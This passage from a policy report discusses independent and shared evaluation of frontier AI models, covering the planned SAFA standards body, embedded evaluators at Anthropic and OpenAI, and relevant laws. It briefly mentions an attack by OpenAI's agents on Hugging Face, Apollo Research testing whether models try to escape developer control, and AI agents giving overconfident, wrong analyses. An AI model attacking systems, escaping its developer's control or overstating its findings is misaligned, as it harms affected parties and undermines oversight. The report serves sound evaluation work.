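Arnav expects the first company to accept independent testing to present itself as the transparent one, which would make its rivals' refusals conspicuous. For example, if five developers' models would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and buyers assume that any developer without a published score has an average model, which here would score 70, then the developers with 90 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too, followed by the one with 60. Only the developer with 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can guess that its model scored poorly.

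This works only if buyers care about the score and notice when it is missing. At present, a developer that avoids independent tests can publish its own flattering score. Governments and businesses could put more pressure on developers by refusing to sign large contracts without independent results, as Arnav suggests. They would need to ask for safety results too, because asking only about performance would do little to encourage tests of dangerous capabilities.

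### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They are modelling the new body, known as SAFA, on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers.

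The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A search covering up to early December found no confirmed launch, so it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article about The Information's reporting, 李 writes that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. The planners were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. Some thought CAISI might not have the resources for increasingly complex tests, but the planners hadn't settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

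SAFA would have much less authority than FINRA if it launched in this form. American brokers generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. SAFA would have no government oversight, according to The Information, and a developer that disliked its tests could presumably leave.

SAFA's coverage could also be a problem for a shared suite. 李 reports that the planners didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards might later cover their models if they became capable enough. Openly available models are the easiest for outsiders to test, so it would be odd to leave them out of a comparison.

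### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see much more than its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions:

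- Developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- Developers shouldn't punish an unwelcome finding with a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
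- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include giving a company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

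| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Investigates whether models try to escape their developer's control |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | More limited | Selected models, training data, test results and staff |
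| Publication | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has to approve | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

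Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which is a fair reading of the published terms.

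Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, but the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This seems to conflict with the forum's condition about other significant business. Accenture may still do good work, but readers will find a favourable report from it less convincing than one from an evaluator without those ties.

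Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem that even full access doesn't guarantee a useful result. When outside researchers investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, Mother Jones reports. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

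Embedded evaluations alone are also not enough to compare companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The review may show whether those tests are good, but not how Anthropic's models would do on them.

Embedded evaluators could still be very useful to a shared suite, because they could check things that are hard to see from outside. With enough access, they could search the training data for test tasks, find out whether the developer discarded any bad runs, and confirm that the released model is the one that was tested.

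### What the law requires

None of the legal requirements below appears to call for a common suite. Two developers could meet the validity and reproducibility requirements in the EU's Code of Practice with sound, repeatable tests that have no tasks in common. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use standardised protocols and tools. It doesn't name a suite, but this requirement could eventually give a shared one a legal role.

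Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. These audits might not produce scores that can be compared across companies, because an auditor could check only whether each company followed its own safety plan.

Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to make developers of the most advanced models allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

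American federal policy relies on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says the accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If each auditor chooses its own tests, the results could be as hard to compare as those from the developers' own tests.

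### Objections from developers and their critics

Developers worry that outside evaluators will reveal trade secrets. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that information valuable to a competitor can also be relevant to a model's risks. This is a serious problem for embedded evaluators, who may need to see training methods. It is much less serious for a shared suite, because an evaluator can run most of the tests with the same kind of access customers have. The evaluator may have more to lose than the developer, since the developer could record the hidden tasks.

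Critics worry about conflicts of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to models, so that no company chose or paid its own evaluators. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, so some public money would help.

Taking one model through all three tiers of the hypothetical cyber suite costs $442,000, which may be too expensive for small developers. But most models stop early, so testing 50 of them costs $1.7 million, which a flat fee of $34,000 per model would cover. Fees based on revenue would charge small companies even less. Either arrangement is better than charging for each tier, which would give developers a reason to keep their scores just below the threshold and evaluators a reason to push those scores above it.

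An industry body also has to consider competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or shut out a competitor. An agreement on how to count refusals is unlikely to do either. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score carries more legal risk, because it limits what the companies sell. An industry body would reduce that risk if it published its measuring rules, let any developer use them, and left release decisions to each company or to governments.

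Finally, a standard might fix methods before anyone knows which ones work. If a regulator had required SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers might still be reporting scores on it despite its faulty tests and contamination. Requiring only the better-understood tests, such as automated tests of coding, would reduce this risk, while tests of propensities could stay experimental. Each required test could also have an expiry date, so that the maintainers would have to justify keeping it.
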